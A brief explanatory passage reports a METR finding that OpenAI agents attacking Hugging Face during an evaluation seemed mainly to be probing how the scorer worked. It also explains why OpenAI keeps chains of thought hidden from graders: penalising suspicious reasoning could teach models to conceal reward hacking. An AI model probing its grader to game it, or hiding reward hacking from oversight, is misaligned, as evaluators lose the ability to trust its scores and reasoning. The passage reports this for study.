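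Agents can try to find out how a grader works even outside training. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. During training, OpenAI hides models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, from automated graders, because penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to conceal its reward hacking instead of giving it up.
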